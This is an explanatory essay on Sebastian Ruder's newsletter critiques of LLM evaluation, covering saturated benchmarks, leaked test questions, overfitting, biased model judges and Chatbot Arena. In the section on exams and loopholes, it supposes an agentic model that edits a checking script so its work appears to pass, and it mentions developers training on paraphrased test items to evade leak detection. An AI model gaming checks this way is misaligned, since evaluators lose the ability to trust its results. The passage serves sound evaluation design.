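# Sebastian Ruder on how to evaluate large language models: his writing in NLP News

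## Ruder's newsletter and the problem of saturated benchmarks

Sebastian Ruder is a researcher in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language, and writes the newsletter NLP News. Between November 2023 and May 2024, he argued there that the public tests people use to compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, had become unreliable measures of what those models can do. He also proposed other ways to test the models.

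His own research is mostly on how well models work across languages, including the many with little text online. In early 2024 he left Google DeepMind for Cohere, a company that builds language models for businesses, where he led the multilingual team. In *Thoughts on the 2024 AI Job Market*, he gave several reasons for the move, including Cohere's openness, its support for remote work (he had a new baby) and a shared goal of making models accessible in more languages. According to *About*, the biography on his website, he is now a research scientist at Meta in Berlin, where he works on the multilingual abilities and evaluation of LLMs. He has also presented a study of compressed multilingual models in which automatic scores severely understated the damage that human evaluation revealed, according to *Sebastian Ruder*, a notice for one of his talks by the Basque research centre HiTZ.

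Ruder, in *About NLP News*, describes the newsletter as "my highlights from research and industry", with some guidance on where research is heading. Its archive goes back to 2017, and Ruder puts the readership at over 26,000 subscribers. Ruder had already written about NLP benchmarks in earlier issues. His criticism of how people test LLMs is mainly in five later ones, which Ruder published within six months:

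- *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2* (15 November 2023), on the datasets that teach models to follow instructions.
- *NLP Research in the Era of LLMs* (19 December 2023), where evaluation is one of five research directions he recommends to people without much computing power.
- *True Zero-shot MT* (27 February 2024), on machine translation for languages that a model has hardly seen.
- *Command R+* (15 April 2024), on a Cohere model, which means that he was writing about his employer's product.
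- *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* (13 May 2024), the only one that is about evaluation from start to finish.

These texts are few and short. The May 2024 issue is roughly a thousand words long and reports only other people's studies. The passage on evaluation in the December issue is four paragraphs long. By June 2026, Ruder had published nothing further in the newsletter. Much of the underlying argument comes from his longer 2021 blog post, *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*.

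### What a benchmark consists of

In that post, Ruder describes a benchmark as one or more datasets, one or more metrics, and a way to combine the results. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 arithmetic problems and 200 questions about short texts. The questions and their correct answers are the datasets, and the metric is the percentage a model gets right. Model A scores 90% on arithmetic and 60% on reading, while model B scores 80% on both. If the designers average the two percentages, B wins by 80% to 75%. If they pool all 1,200 questions, A wins by 85% to 80%. The rule for combining scores can therefore decide the ranking, even when the models' answers stay the same.

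Ruder wrote that by May 2024 the field had narrowed to a small set of standard tests, and he named three. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions on a wide range of academic and professional subjects. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems. HumanEval asks a model to write short programs, which the testers run to see whether they work. Ruder described MMLU as "general natural language understanding", though in December 2023 he had grouped it with tests that focus on exams, which is closer to what its questions are like.

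### Saturation, and a chart from 2021

Ruder calls a benchmark saturated when models score above humans on it, and he argues that the time from a benchmark's creation to its saturation has shrunk dramatically. His evidence is a chart from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook AI Research and several universities. The chart shows the best scores over the years on well-known tests, including MNIST (reading handwritten digits), Switchboard (transcribing telephone conversations), SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) and GLUE (a collection of language-understanding tasks).

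These tests use different metrics, so Kiela and colleagues rescaled them. On every curve the first score sits at −1 and the human score at 0. With s for a model's score, s₀ for the first score and h for the human one, a straight-line rescaling gives:

y = (s − h) / (h − s₀)

If the first model scored 60 and people score 90, a model with 80 lands at −0.33 and a model with 93 at +0.1. The formula also works for error rates, where lower is better. One unit of height is the gap between the first model's score and the human score on that particular test, so comparing the heights of two curves is not very informative. Readers can still compare how long each curve took to cross zero.

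Ruder has given two different figures for how long models took to beat people on the older tests. In 2021 he wrote that they needed "more than 15 years" on MNIST or Switchboard, and about a year on GLUE and SQuAD 2.0. His 2024 caption to the same chart gives "20+ years" for the older tests and one to two for the newer ones. The introduction to *Dynabench*, by Kiela and colleagues, contrasts "decades" with "just a few years" but gives no figure for MNIST or Switchboard. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on the same project that Kiela co-wrote, gives "several years" for MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet (a photo-recognition test) and about a year for SQuAD, GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE. Potts (2021), a co-author of *Dynabench*, showed the curves in a talk on a time axis marked from 2000 to 2020.

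Ruder most likely read both figures off the curves by eye. They also depend on the starting year. Thrush and colleagues cite a 1992 paper for Switchboard and a 1998 paper for MNIST, so "20+ years" would put the MNIST crossing in 2018 or later. "More than 15" is a weaker claim and therefore safer to repeat. Either figure is much larger than the one for GLUE.

The chart's age is a bigger weakness. It contains none of the three tests that worried Ruder in 2024, and half of the classic examples (digits, photos, telephone speech) do not test language understanding. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a company blog post, calls the chart "hopelessly outdated" and proposes new plots built on language-model benchmarks. The chart therefore shows a trend that began before MMLU and GSM8K mattered.

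### Why beating people on a test does not settle the matter

In 2021, Ruder asked whether superhuman scores meant that researchers had solved natural language processing, and answered "Far from it." The reasoning is that a test is a sample of questions that particular people wrote under particular conditions, and a model can do well on them in ways that fail elsewhere.

The clearest case is SNLI, a test of inference in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the second sentences, and their writing habits hinted at the labels. Ruder cites Gururangan and colleagues (2018), who found that a model can often pick the right label from the second sentence alone, without judging whether it follows from the first. For SQuAD, he cites Jia and Liang (2017), who misled question-answering models by inserting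 a sentence into the passage.

Kiela and colleagues give figures for the gap. For a dataset called ANLI, annotators wrote inference examples while testing them on a current model, trying to make it fail, and other people checked the labels. Models that reached 90% or more on SNLI and a similar test scored no higher than 50% on ANLI's second and third rounds, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the annotators were selecting for questions that models get wrong. In the later rounds, fewer than one in ten of their attempts produced a verified model error. So the models handled most of what the annotators wrote, but still had many failures that the ordinary test had not revealed. Those models date from 2020 or earlier, and ANLI doesn't show what current ones can do, but scoring above humans on a benchmark doesn't show that any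 model has solved the task.

The human score is itself an unreliable standard. Kiela and colleagues speak of "the narrow criteria used to define human performance". Combined scores can also hide tasks on which models do worse than people. Ruder noted that models had passed people on most GLUE tasks but still trailed them on some, such as CoLA, which tests the ability to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. He also takes a point from Bowman and Dahl (2021): where annotators disagree about the right answer, a model can learn how they tend to resolve the disagreement, and so outscore a person whose reading is equally defensible.

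### From outpaced tests to a "benchmark crisis"

Ruder argued in 2021 that the field's testing habits dated from a time when models were weak. Researchers scored systems with a single metric on static tests, using abstract versions of the tasks people care about.

Ruder cites Marie and colleagues (2021), who found that 82% of machine translation papers from 2019 and 2020 evaluated only with BLEU, which scores a translation by counting the word sequences it shares with a human translation. Researchers had proposed 108 alternative metrics over the previous decade, many of which agree better with human judgement. Ruder borrows an explanation from the linguist Mark Liberman. Research that aims decades ahead can use a crude metric as long as it points roughly in the right direction, but a product that people will use soon needs a metric that reflects how serious its errors are. Researchers were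 still using crude metrics even though their models were now close to being used in products. Plain accuracy, for example, treats mistaking a very negative review for a very positive one as no worse than mistaking a positive review for a very positive one, which hardly matters.

The complaint about static tests is that the questions stay fixed while the models improve. Ruder wanted the community to manage a versioned collection of datasets, dropping or down-weighting a dataset once models reached human level on it and continuing to add harder ones. His example of an abstract task was the IMDb film-review test, which contains equal numbers of strongly positive and strongly negative reviews but none of the lukewarm ones that any real application would encounter.

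In December 2023, Ruder looked back at this post and wrote that "not much has changed since then". He found the same faults in newer LLM benchmarks. HELM and Super-NaturalInstructions still consisted mainly of standard NLP tasks, most of them about single sentences, while MMLU and AGIEval were built around exams. None of these reflected the range of things people wanted LLMs to do. He also worried that models had probably seen the test questions during training, a problem his 2021 diagnosis had not included.

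Five months later, Ruder wrote of a "benchmark crisis". Besides faster saturation, he now named two problems, memorization and overfitting. Memorization raises a model's score because test items appeared in its training data, while overfitting happens when developers tune a model to a test. He observed that researchers were falling back on a model's "vibe", the feel of talking to it.

Ruder's tone changed because the problem with benchmarks changed. A test that is too easy or too artificial still measures something, and its designers can write a harder or more realistic one, as Ruder recommended in 2021. But if a model may have seen the answers, a high score no longer shows that it can do even the narrow task, so in 2024 he advised relying less on public results altogether. It is hard to say whether the situation deserved the word "crisis", because Ruder didn't measure how many benchmarks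 were in trouble, and his only evidence of saturation was the 2021 chart.

### How much saturation there is now

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 showed high or very high saturation. They define saturation differently from Ruder. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models have become statistically indistinguishable from one another and have approached the highest score observed on it. They don't use human scores because these are often missing or inconsistent. A test on which models beat people but still differ clearly from one another is therefore saturated by Ruder's definition but not by theirs.

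Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and S = exp(−R²)

SE, the standard error of the difference, shrinks as the number of test questions grows. An S near 1 means the top models' scores are close together. Akhtar and colleagues count an S of 0.7 or above as high, which corresponds to a gap smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

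Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating, and this choice strongly affects the results. On a test with 10,000 questions where the top model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, the square root gives a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points and an S of 0.82, so the test is highly saturated. The full 10,000 gives a standard error of about 0.44 points and an S of practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues compared the two methods on their sample, the order of the benchmarks held up well, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five bands. The ranking is therefore more robust than the headline finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so the 29 benchmarks classed as saturated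 can include tests on which all the top models are stuck at a low level.

Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months were already saturated, meaning that, by their measure, they no longer separated the leading models. The figure for benchmarks more than five years old was 54.5%, but the difference between the age groups is not statistically significant. The figure for new benchmarks matters more for Ruder's claim, because two years is about the lifespan he had read off the chart for GLUE and SQuAD 2.0.

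## How leaked test questions and overfitting inflate scores

Memorization and overfitting, the two problems that Ruder named alongside saturation, can each make a benchmark score overstate what a model can do.

A model can memorize a test without anyone intending it to. Researchers post a test online, and other people copy it to GitHub (a site for sharing code) and elsewhere. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, collects the copies, and developers who train their next model on a recent snapshot include the test unless they filter it out. Ruder adds that training on a question makes the correct answer more likely even if the model doesn't memorize it. Suppose a model would score 60% on a test it had never seen. If a fifth of the questions have leaked and it gets 90% of those right, its score rises to 66%.

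Developers have a commercial motive to overfit. Ruder wrote that a couple of percentage points on a test like MMLU "can make or break an investor presentation" or persuade a customer to try a model. Under this pressure, developers may train on synthetic data (exercises written by another model), which may resemble the test more than what users ask for. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability, even if the training data contained no test questions.

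### Models that can continue a test question

Ruder's first piece of evidence was that Aquila2 and Qwen, two Chinese families of models, repeat items word for word from GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder maths problems. He took this from *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), in which Xu, Wang and colleagues examined 31 models. They cut each item (the question followed by its solution) at five random points and had the model continue from each. If all five continuations match the original for the next five tokens (words or pieces of words), the item was probably in the model's training data.

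A fluent model will also guess some continuations correctly. Xu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT paraphrase the items and measured how far accuracy fell. In their example, a model gets 38.47% of the continuations right on the originals and 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative fall of 44%. They then compared the falls on a benchmark's training and test questions. Developers may legitimately train on the training questions, as OpenAI disclosed it had done for GPT-4, but the test questions should stay unseen.

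About half of the models showed signs of having been trained on questions from the training sets. Qwen-1.8B, a small model, continued all five snippets correctly for 223 GSM8K training items, 67 MATH training items and 25 MATH test items. Those 25 are under 1% of the roughly 3,000 test items in the sample, so word-for-word recall alone could have added less than a point to the model's MATH score.

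Aquila2 was accidentally trained on the entire GSM8K test set, yet the exact-match method had difficulty detecting this. Where GSM8K marks the answer with a row of hash signs, Aquila2 wrote "The answer is", presumably because it was trained on a reformatted copy. So a model can have seen a whole test without reciting it, and "verbatim" describes Qwen better than Aquila2. Comparing training and test questions also fails if both leaked equally, because the difference is then close to zero. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) provides some corroboration for Qwen. It applied another detection method to 35 open models on four multiple-choice benchmarks and again found a high risk of leakage in the Qwen family.

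A model's recall of a test question shows that the question was in its training data, but not how much this raised its score. Ravaut, Ding and colleagues (2024) report mixed results on the size of the increase in *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*. The developers of GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-4 compared scores on leaked and clean items and found mostly small differences, although their searches for matching strings would have missed reworded copies. Llama 3's developers, however, found an effect on two benchmarks. In a controlled experiment, researchers trained GPT-2 from scratch with and without items from four benchmarks, and including the items clearly raised the scores.

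### Scores before and after the training cut-off

Another way to look for contamination is to use dates, since a model cannot have trained on a problem written after its developers stopped collecting data. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, both with a training data cut-off in September 2021, on problems from Codeforces (a site for programming contests) and Project Euler (mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code).

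Newer problems might be harder, so a fall in scores would not be enough to show that older ones had leaked. Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem appeared on GitHub, and checked whether the models did better on widely copied problems of the same difficulty. On 6,738 older Codeforces problems, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of that count raised GPT-4's odds of passing a test case by 4.5%, which would turn a 50% chance into 51.1%. On older Project Euler problems, the odds rose by 47.8%, which would turn 50% into 59.6%. On the 1,378 newer Codeforces problems, GPT-4 did no better on problems with more GitHub copies. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so newer Project Euler problems.

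One would expect this pattern if the models had trained on the copies, but some of the evidence is weaker. GPT-3.5 Turbo's association on Project Euler was not statistically significant, and the models were no better at recalling the titles of widely copied problems. Roberts and colleagues also could not rule out an unmeasured cause. Ruder summarized the study by saying that GPT models do "much better" on problems from before the cut-off. That phrase fits the Codeforces regression less well than it fits an informal check cited in the paper, in which GPT-4 solved all ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

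Ruder claimed that, on classification tasks they cannot have seen, models barely beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. If 60% of film reviews in a test are positive, a program that answers "positive" every time scores 60%. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, ran 12 models on 16 classification tasks. Of the 192 combinations, 56 paired a model with a dataset released after the model's training data was collected. Li and Flanigan removed five in which the model could write examples of the task when asked. The model beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin in only one of the remaining 51.

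There are good reasons not to generalize from this. Li and Flanigan studied whether a model had seen any examples of the task, which is a broader question than whether test items had leaked. A model that had seen examples would not really be doing the task unprepared. The five combinations they removed may also have been among the more promising ones, because a capable model can invent an example of a task without having seen the dataset. They did check that the newer tasks were no harder for models trained specifically on them. But as Ruder points out in a footnote, the most powerful model in the study was the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and he expected stronger models to do better.

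A later model shows the same before-and-after pattern. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of Java programming tasks from before its cut-off and 32.8% of those from after it. In Scala, the rate dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, it stayed low and stable. If the newer tasks were simply harder, the rate would probably have fallen in those languages too, though low scores have less room to fall.

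### A fresh copy of an old test

Ruder's discussion of overfitting relied on *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024). They commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Human annotators saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without using a language model. A model that has really learned school arithmetic should score about the same on both tests.

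How large a gap would mean anything? Suppose a model scores 80% on one test and 70% on the other, and each has 1,205 questions. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,205 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,205) ≈ 0.0175

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 1.75 percentage points. A ten-point fall is 5.7 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in ten million comparisons. A fall from 80% to 77% is only 1.8 standard errors, which is unremarkable when testing dozens of models. With 100 questions per test, even the ten-point fall would be 1.6 standard errors.

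The calculation rules out luck, but the new test could still be harder, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two tests' difficulty in several ways. People who tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, annotators solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new test was if anything slightly easier. Two older models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

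The largest drop depends on the version of the paper. Ruder's caption gives 10% for Mistral and Phi models. Cruz and Aji (2026) cite 13% in *LLM Olympiad*, a proposal for sealed tests. The final version gives at most 8%, which is the figure to use. Zhang and colleagues posted the first version on 1 May 2024, twelve days before Ruder's issue, and the last on 22 November. The final results include answers they collected from commercial models as late as July, so Ruder was working from earlier figures. The 13% most likely comes from an early version too.

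Ruder also leaves out the study's finding that the strongest models showed little or no overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest either that these models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen GSM8K, or that their developers had filtered their data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, so a model with an inflated score can still have real ability.

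Leaks explained only part of the drops. Scores tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions, but the correlation was 0.36. One of the most overfit models gave those questions a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models had a few GSM8K items in their training data and their scores hardly dropped. This supports Ruder's decision to treat overfitting as a separate problem from leaks. Synthetic data may have caused the overfitting, as he suggested, but developers could also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or tried several versions of a model and kept the one with the best benchmark score.

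### What Ruder's remedies cost

Ruder took three remedies from the survey by Ravaut and colleagues. One is to encrypt test files so that web crawlers cannot read the questions, as with the translation benchmark MTOB. But anyone who runs the test has to decrypt it, and Ruder warns that a single unencrypted copy is hard to contain. Asking developers to leave a test out of their training data is even less reliable. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, has a marker so that developers can find and exclude it, but Roberts and colleagues note that BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data.

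Ruder next suggests scanning new tests for leaks and using only clean ones. This is simple with access to the training data, but few outsiders have it. The rest have to infer from a model's behavior whether it has seen a text, and one evaluation in the survey found that such methods hardly beat guessing on the models it tested. A developer who wants to cheat can also train on paraphrases of the test, which several kinds of detector fail to catch.

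It is hard to keep test data away from commercial APIs, the interfaces through which outsiders send questions to a company's model. Anyone who tests such a model has to send it the questions, and the company may keep them. Ravaut and colleagues cite a review of 225 papers which found that in about 42% of those it examined, researchers had passed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, some 4.7 million items in all. Researchers could refuse to test a model unless its owner promises not to train on the questions, but then they might have no results for some of the most widely used models. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k to the companies and held back a few extra problems in case it leaked.

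Ruder also wanted people to write new test items from scratch, and designers to use internet text sparingly and never as the source of the solution. This is laborious even for school arithmetic. Scale AI needed three weeks and a team that included maths teachers to build GSM1k. The annotators wrote 2,108 problems, and about a third failed because a second person got a different answer. After an audit and some matching to GSM8K, 57% were left. Questions that challenge current models require writers who are harder to find and more expensive.

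### Exams and loopholes

His last proposal was to run LLM tests like exams for people. Exam boards assume that candidates have worked through every past exam, so they write new questions each time. Ruder wanted the designers of LLM tests to do the same, and to account for "a willingness to exploit loopholes".

He did not say whose willingness he meant, but he was probably thinking of developers, since his argument is about commercial pressure and training on tests. A developer can exploit a loophole by training on paraphrased questions, or by publishing only the flattering results, a practice that *GardenBench* (2026) describes as common.

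But the model is the candidate in Ruder's exam analogy, and models that act as agents can exploit loopholes themselves. Suppose a tester asks a model to repair a program and counts the job as done when a checking script reports success. The model could edit the script. New questions wouldn't prevent this, because the cheating happens during the test. The testers would have to put the script out of the model's reach and check what the model did as well as the result. Cruz and Aji ask organizers to search tasks for scoring loopholes beforehand and to log the model's use of tools. Anyone using Ruder's analogy today should plan for this kind of cheating as well as for leaked questions.

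### Tests that outsiders cannot inspect

The main objection to secret tests is that readers have to trust whoever runs them. Roberts and colleagues warned that private benchmarks could reduce transparency and lead several groups to duplicate work. Outsiders also can't check a secret test for mistakes. Cruz and Aji cite a study in which researchers corrected faulty items in GSM8K. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original, but on the corrected version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The researchers could find the faults because GSM8K is public, and if it had been secret, the two models might still look equal.

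One answer is to keep the questions secret only temporarily. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k by June 2025, or earlier if open models reached 95% on it. Cruz and Aji propose an event at which organizers seal the questions, developers commit to a fixed version of their model, and the organizers run every model with the same software. The organizers publish everything afterwards. Before the event, they publish a hash of the encrypted question file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, so outsiders can later confirm that the questions stayed the same. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar scheme on a blockchain.

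A hash cannot show that the questions are good, or that nobody on the committee leaked them. If a model runs on its owner's servers, the organizers can't be sure that the owner has left it unchanged. Cruz and Aji admit this, and would report such results separately from those of models that the organizers run themselves. They have not yet tested their proposal.

Regular renewal has more support. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) examined benchmarks with annual editions, using a score meant to measure how much a model relies on memorized material. For all six models, the median score was 5 to 15 percentage points lower on editions released after the model's training cut-off. Because the score measures contamination, it doesn't show how much old editions raise a model's accuracy. The drop suggests that new editions are less contaminated, at least until developers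 train the next model. Renewal also partly answers the objection about secrecy, since outsiders can inspect old editions while the next one stays private.

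## Human votes and model judges

A program can mark arithmetic problems like those in GSM1k because each has one right answer, but many chatbot requests have no single right answer. Thousands of different texts could serve as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and a word-matching metric like BLEU would give most of them low scores. Developers therefore had either another language model or members of the public judge the answers. In *Instruction Tuning Vol. 2*, Ruder thought both were biased and saw "no clear gold standard".

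### How MT-Bench works

The Hawaii request comes from MT-Bench, a test that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). It has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. The follow-up to the Hawaii question asks the model to rewrite its blog post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 judges the answers, either by marking each one out of ten or by picking the better of two models' answers.

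Zheng and colleagues checked the judge by having 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. With ties included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The judge was therefore least dependable for choosing between models of similar quality, a choice people often consult a benchmark to make.

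GPT-4 also graded maths poorly. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and it could be misled even on a problem it solved correctly when asked separately. When Zheng and colleagues had it solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to three.

### Longer answers and first answers

In a footnote in *Command R+*, Ruder writes that model judges are biased toward longer answers and by the order in which the answers appear.

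Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how the order of answers affects model judges in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*. They compared Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with ChatGPT on 80 questions and had each judge compare every pair of answers twice, in both orders. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. GPT-4 changed its verdict on 37 questions. ChatGPT, as a judge, favored the second answer and changed its verdict on 66, although both judges had instructions to ignore the order. When Vicuna was compared with a weaker model, Alpaca-13B, GPT-4 changed its verdict on only four questions, so order matters most when the answers are close in quality.

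One remedy is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Wang and colleagues average the scores from both orders and make the judge explain its reasoning before scoring. These changes raised GPT-4's agreement with the majority verdict of three human annotators from 52.7% to 62.5%. Individual annotators averaged 71.7%, but that figure is inflated because each annotator's own vote helped determine the majority verdict.

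Swapping the order of two answers doesn't cancel out the effect of their length. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in about 100 or 50 words, with deliberate mistakes in some answers. Crowdworkers, experts and two models then compared the answers in pairs. The table gives some of the resulting ratings, which work like chess ratings and are comparable only within a column.

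| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |

GPT-4 rated long answers with about three minor errors 110 points higher than short, correct ones, partly because judges were told to consider the level of detail. Crowdworkers did worse, preferring long answers even when these had major errors, such as advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to reduce stress. The experts, who judged a sample of 200 comparisons, did not show this preference. Replacing GPT-4 with crowdworkers would therefore not have removed the bias towards length, and fewer factual errors would have been caught.

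### Learning to please the judge

Developers who know that GPT-4 will grade their models can train them on text that GPT-4 wrote. Ruder warned in May 2024 that this would raise a model's MT-Bench score while teaching it GPT-4's style but not its accuracy.

Some of the evidence comes from the MT-Bench paper, in which Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a model not yet tuned for chat, on about 3,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Its MT-Bench score more than doubled, from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. Part of the MT-Bench gain is real, because a model that follows instructions is more useful than one that doesn't, but the model had learned few new facts.

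In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. As the training data grew, the models sounded more like ChatGPT. They became more likely to answer with a list when ChatGPT did, with the rate rising from 13% to 81%. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31.

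Ruder gave two differing accounts of the problem. In November 2023 he wrote that imitators "may thus fool human raters", but in May 2024 he wrote that such models do worse "when tested by humans". The earlier account is more accurate. In the study, human raters were fooled about as much as GPT-4 was, though GPT-4 had a slightly stronger preference for the real ChatGPT. The factual tests revealed the gap. Ruder's later wording could still hold for experts who take the time to check.

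### Panels and smaller questions

One partial remedy is to use several models as judges. For two question-answering tests of Command R+, Cohere used what Ruder calls a committee of LLM judges, to reduce the bias of any one of them. This works if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. If they all err on the same answers, it is right only 80% of the time.

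Wu and Aji measured agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4 and Claude 1 scored 0.51 with each other but only 0.09 to 0.14 with the human groups. The two models probably shared some preferences, which a panel would not cancel out. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) tested a panel of different models by treating crowd votes from Chatbot Arena as the truth, so a panel could also score well in that test by sharing the crowd's preferences.

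The other remedy, which Ruder suggested in December 2023, is to split a task into parts that are easier to check. A tester who cannot easily grade a whole summary can check its length with a program and its names and dates against the source. When Wu and Aji asked for separate verdicts on accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4 became better at penalizing factual errors, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly. In *EMNLP 2023 Primer*, Ruder (2023) described a similar approach, a metric called InstructScore, in which a model marks and explains each error in a text. It matched human judgement at least as well as existing metrics did. Some qualities, such as whether a story is good, are harder to split into parts.

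### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and sees two answers, labelled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can continue the conversation and then vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote.

Counting wins would be unfair, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. The operators instead use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from paired contests, and look for the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of two models, the chance that A wins is:

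P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

When a model rated 1300 faces one rated 1200, the exponent is −0.25 and the first model's chance of winning is 1 / 1.562, or 64%. A model with a 100-point lead therefore loses about one comparison in three.

In April 2024, Ruder argued that the Arena was the closest thing available to a test on realistic use, because visitors bring their own requests. He also saw "no risk of data contamination", because the conversations are always new. The post was promoting Command R+, a model from his employer, Cohere. Cohere benefited from the Arena's ranking, which placed Command R+ first among models with downloadable weights and above some versions of GPT-4.

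He also listed its weaknesses. Short chats often fail to reveal a model's more advanced abilities, and a confident answer can win even if it is false. In May, Ruder added that formatting, style and humor sway voters, that the prompts cover a narrow range of subjects, and that the quality of the conversations varies greatly. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the operators' own paper, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of experts. Wu and Aji found almost none (a kappa of 0.08), though the answers they tested all came from GPT-4 and differed mainly in their planted flaws. The crowd may well be able to tell a good model from a bad one but still miss an error in a fluent answer.

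Ruder had written in December 2023 that human ratings become less reliable as tasks become more complex, and that only experts may be qualified to judge specialized work. Disagreement between raters can also reflect real differences of view. Suppose 60% of voters like brief answers and 40% like detailed ones. A model that answers briefly would then rate about 70 points above an equally accurate one that answers in detail, and the ranking would mislead the 40% who prefer detail.

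### How fresh the prompts are

A year after Ruder's post, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million Arena comparisons. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere. The authors disclose that they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than proprietary models did. Cohere thus had an interest in criticising the Arena in 2025, though in 2024 it had an interest in praising it.

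Their data contradicts the claim of "no risk". Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January, or 9% if close paraphrases are counted. A developer who trains on one month's prompts has therefore seen part of the next month's test. This is less serious than a leak of GSM8K, because the prompts come without correct answers.

Knowing what kinds of questions voters ask is probably more useful than having seen the repeated prompts. Companies that serve a model through their own API see every prompt it receives, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7%. To test how much this data helps, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. On ArenaHard, a set of 500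 difficult Arena prompts, the copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B. The gain did not carry over to MMLU, where they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a model judge and no human votes, so the result does not show what would happen on the Arena. The objection is fair, because model judges readily reward style. Singh and colleagues had anticipated it, noting that ArenaHard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for one trained on Arena conversations.

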